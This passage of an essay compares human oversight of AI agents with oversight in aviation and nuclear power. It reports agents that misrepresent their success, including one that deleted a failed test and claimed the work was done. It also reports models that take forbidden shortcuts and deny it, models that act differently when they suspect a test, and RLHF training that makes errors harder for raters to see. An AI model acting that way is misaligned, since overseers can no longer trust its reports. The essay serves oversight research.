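These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. But in most of the cases, the overseers had the evidence in front of them. The reactor's operators could read both the pressure and the water level, the crew of flight 447 heard a stall warning for 54 seconds, and the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. They misread the evidence or did not act on it because they expected something else, so making them watch more closely would not have helped much.

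Telling people about a danger also did little. Drivers still crashed after receiving explicit instructions, and the second 737 MAX crashed four months after a directive had described the failure. Practice helped more, but mainly with failures similar to those practised. Redesign helped most when it removed a decision or a misleading cue. Designs that only added information, such as a more realistic horizon or an explanation of the AI's advice, often made no difference to how well people could tell what was correct.

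In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) describes an "automation conundrum". The more work automation takes over and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to step in. Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation or working with it. She expects the same problem with AI, because overseers still have to watch the system and step in, whatever kind of software it uses. This is a good reason to take the older research seriously, though some findings may apply better than others.

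### Models change within months

A pilot who learns how a Boeing 747 behaves can use that knowledge for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and an overseer's knowledge of where a model fails goes out of date with each change.

One person can learn little in that time. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. By a rough calculation, a developer who runs 20 sessions a week would meet about seven such cases in four months, and would probably overlook some. By comparison, one player in a simple factory game needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour did not matter. A company with 500 such developers would have about 3,400 cases. It could look for patterns in them and tell everyone what to watch for, much as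 aviation authorities do with collision warnings.

Models are replaced quickly, which is a reason to prefer remedies that still work after an update over teaching people the weaknesses of one model. One such remedy is to require confirmation before any irreversible action.

Monitoring software can go out of date too. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to coding agents at AI companies. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor's rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

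Quick replacement also has an advantage, because a developer can correct a fault for every user within weeks. By contrast, engineers took nearly six years to develop and validate the latest version of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used in aircraft.

### Most AI users have no licence and no simulator

Reactor operators have to requalify in a simulator, and European airport screeners who find too few planted threats must retrain. Most people who approve an AI agent's actions never take a comparable test, so results from licensed operators may make AI oversight look better than it is. But people with no training also have more to gain from training, since half an hour of varied practice made a large difference even to airline pilots.

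Users are unlikely to notice that they need practice. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness had very little relation to objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. An employer who offers training only on request will probably miss many of the people who need it most.

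Practice should be cheaper than in aviation. A flight simulator is an expensive imitation of an aircraft. An AI agent in a practice project is the same software that people use at work, so a company can rehearse with the real system at little cost. (This is less of an advantage if the agent behaves differently in an exercise.)

### When experts disagree about the answer

Any flight instructor can tell whether a pilot has recovered from a stall, but experts often disagree about a treatment plan or a tutor's reply. That disagreement limits what researchers can measure by planting errors and checking whether supervisors catch them.

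Suppose two experts each sort 100 AI outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, and agree on 80 of them. An overseer who always agreed with the first expert would score only 80% against the second expert's answers. An employer who relied on that score might send a competent overseer for unnecessary training.

Drills carry over well to errors that nobody disputes, such as a tenfold overdose or a command that deletes a customer's database. For matters of judgement, an organisation first has to agree on a standard, because otherwise more training may only teach people the instructor's opinion. The university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant had no such standard.

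The rule that pilots must obey collision warnings carries over even less. It depends on agreement about what counts as failure and on very large simulations, and a company that told its doctors to always follow an AI's treatment plan would have neither.

### Turning a wheel and approving a command

A pilot who rolls the wrong way and a developer who approves a command without reading it are both responding to a familiar cue, but the two habits probably work differently. In the key-pressing experiments, old responses came back mainly under time pressure, whereas a developer can take as long as they like over an approval prompt. They may skip the text because they have learned that reading it rarely changes their decision.

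If so, the two habits need different remedies. A short compulsory delay should help with a motor habit, because it gives the newer response time to form. A delay before approval gives the developer time to read the prompt but no better reason to read it. Showing prompts only for actions that matter would make each one more worth reading.

The nuclear handbook's figures for reversed controls are therefore a poor guide to approval prompts. Its figures for repeated nuisance alarms are more relevant, and research on rare targets is even more so. Both suggest that people will refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on, as Anthropic's testers did. No experiment seems to compare the two kinds of habit directly, so the argument for different remedies is still an inference.

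### Errors that look right

If a developer trains an AI model on human approval, the model's errors can become harder to spot because people have learned to check for them, which does not happen when pilots learn to check for a broken sensor.

Developers commonly train models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to imitate their ratings, and the developer then trains the model to score well with that program. If the raters overlook certain errors, the model can score well while making them.

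Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They used two small language models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one imitating people who judged answers of this kind and the other imitating the general preferences of chatbot users.

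Thirty-five people with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
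| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the models' answers, although the answers hardly became more accurate. Raters accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers from the model with task-specific training, compared with 41.0% before that training. Each question had two possible answers, so the raters would have done better on these wrong answers by tossing a coin. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

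The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the raters' tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

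A second rater would have been of limited help, because raters' verdicts on the programs correlated more strongly with each other (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with whether the programs were correct (0.49). Two people can wrongly agree that a program works because they both ran the same easy tests.

Both models were small and are now old, and the raters had little time. Developers can also reward a model for passing thorough automatic tests, which should leave less room for errors of this kind. The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to see, but not how often this happens in current products.

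Later studies have found that current agents do give misleading accounts of their work. In one session that Zhang studied, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests. The agent deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models in a British government study took forbidden shortcuts and did not reliably admit it when asked. The researchers did not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but warned that users could be misled where results are hard to check. Neither study establishes that training on human approval caused the misleading accounts.

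A checklist of common errors, a standard tool in aviation and nuclear power, is less useful for supervising AI models. Training can remove the errors on the list from a model and leave the rest. Aviation and nuclear power have no close equivalent of this problem, and the checklist stays useful there because equipment does not change in response to it. Overseers of AI models therefore also need checks that played no part in the model's training.

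Reviewers may also do better to test an agent's work before reading its explanation. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that reviewers tend to accept an agent's own explanation of its code. They add that an agent's blind spots can end up in the tests it writes, which later reviewers then use to judge what is normal.

### Models that suspect a test

Airport screeners may search more carefully if they recognise the person testing them. An AI model can also recognise a test, unlike a simulated aircraft. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

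The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, returned to the subject in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

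A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

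How the models interpreted the test seems to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly interpreted it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the test situations only roughly matched the real ones. The effect of the wording is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the models were told.

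*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% when the task included a line saying that it measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

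Anthropic's audit linked a model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected a test.

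People who practise with a live model in an artificial exercise may therefore prepare for behaviour they will not see at work, and the exercise could make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Planted errors mostly avoid this problem because the organisation chooses the fault and the model's reaction does not matter. They measure how well the person catches that fault but cannot show which faults the model will produce.

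Developers can make rehearsals more realistic by building them from real use. OpenAI uses recent data from its products to predict how often a new model will misbehave, but outside researchers generally cannot get such data because users' conversations are private. Even in these simulations, a model can detect that the setting is artificial if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results, Infobae reports. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Trainers would have to keep replacing their exercises, much as airports replace pictures of weapons that screeners find too easy to spot.

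### What AI overseers can do that pilots cannot

Supervising AI also has some advantages over flying. A crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think, but a company can often safely pause an AI agent for an hour or a week. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had suspended internal use of a new model after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into tests, changed the model's behaviour, and began to monitor where a whole sequence of actions was heading as well as whether each action was allowed. As the model's results on these tests improved, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

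People can also rerun an AI agent's task from the same point, change one instruction, and see whether the failure returns. Accident investigators can rarely do this. After the Crossair crash, they could only list the captain's return to an old way of reading the display as a possible factor. Since a model may respond differently each time, people would need to run each version several times before drawing a conclusion.

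A manager can also split up the checking. One person might compare the agent's plan with the original request, while another tests the finished work without seeing the agent's explanation. This makes it less likely that both people make the same mistake.

Other software can check every action without getting tired. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or call for human review. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security. That may be soon enough to undo a bad file edit but too late to stop a password from leaking. An agent can also interfere with monitoring by accident. Infobae describes an agent at OpenAI that a user had told not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off.

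Finally, developers can make the system itself more predictable. The engineers behind ACAS X made its orders easier for pilots to accept by penalizing the system for reversing them, and AI developers could similarly train an agent to ask before it deletes anything. They should judge the result by what the agent does, not by whether users approve of it, or they could recreate the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

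### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
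- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because a second person who knows the first one's answer adds much less protection.

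These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers who use coding agents for ordinary software will mostly fall outside Article 14.

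The evidence is weakest for the point about automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented it, so making overseers aware of it is unlikely to be enough. The power to override an output has better support, but employers can easily undermine it. In one experiment, people rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the right one themselves. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where overseers only seem to have influence, for example because their workplace ignores their objections by default.

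### How critics and defenders read the evidence

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that the Act assumes oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define what it requires. They cite a warning that a person in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell", someone who ticks a box in a process that is really automatic.

Manheim and Homewood also think that live oversight is impossible for some systems, because some act too quickly and others are too hard to understand. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, for instance, even the program's developers often cannot foresee the effects. A second reviewer can catch an error that the first overlooked, but not one that neither knows enough to recognise. Manheim and Homewood want a clearer distinction between limits that prevent harm and reviews that find it afterwards, and they want companies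 to document how each is supposed to work.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they are more hopeful. They point to studies in which operators found a system's errors, and to designs that combine the strengths of people and machines. In one such design, the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from these sets than from all possible answers. The method needs past cases with known answers to set the probability, so it is less suitable where experts disagree.

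They also hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if that person had the power, knowledge and self-control that effective oversight requires. An employer who gives a reviewer hundreds of prompts and no time to read them has therefore not appointed an effective overseer, and cannot fairly blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

The two sides differ mainly on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. A critic can argue from this against relying on human approval until someone shows that it works. A defender can reply that the testers' job was badly designed and that the law should require a better one. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a company might meet every point on its list while its overseers miss most errors.

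Sterz and colleagues cite Green's proposal to require evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so. Gathering this evidence takes time. A hospital department that only rarely plants errors to test its staff might need a year to estimate with any precision what share they catch, and by then it might be using a different model.
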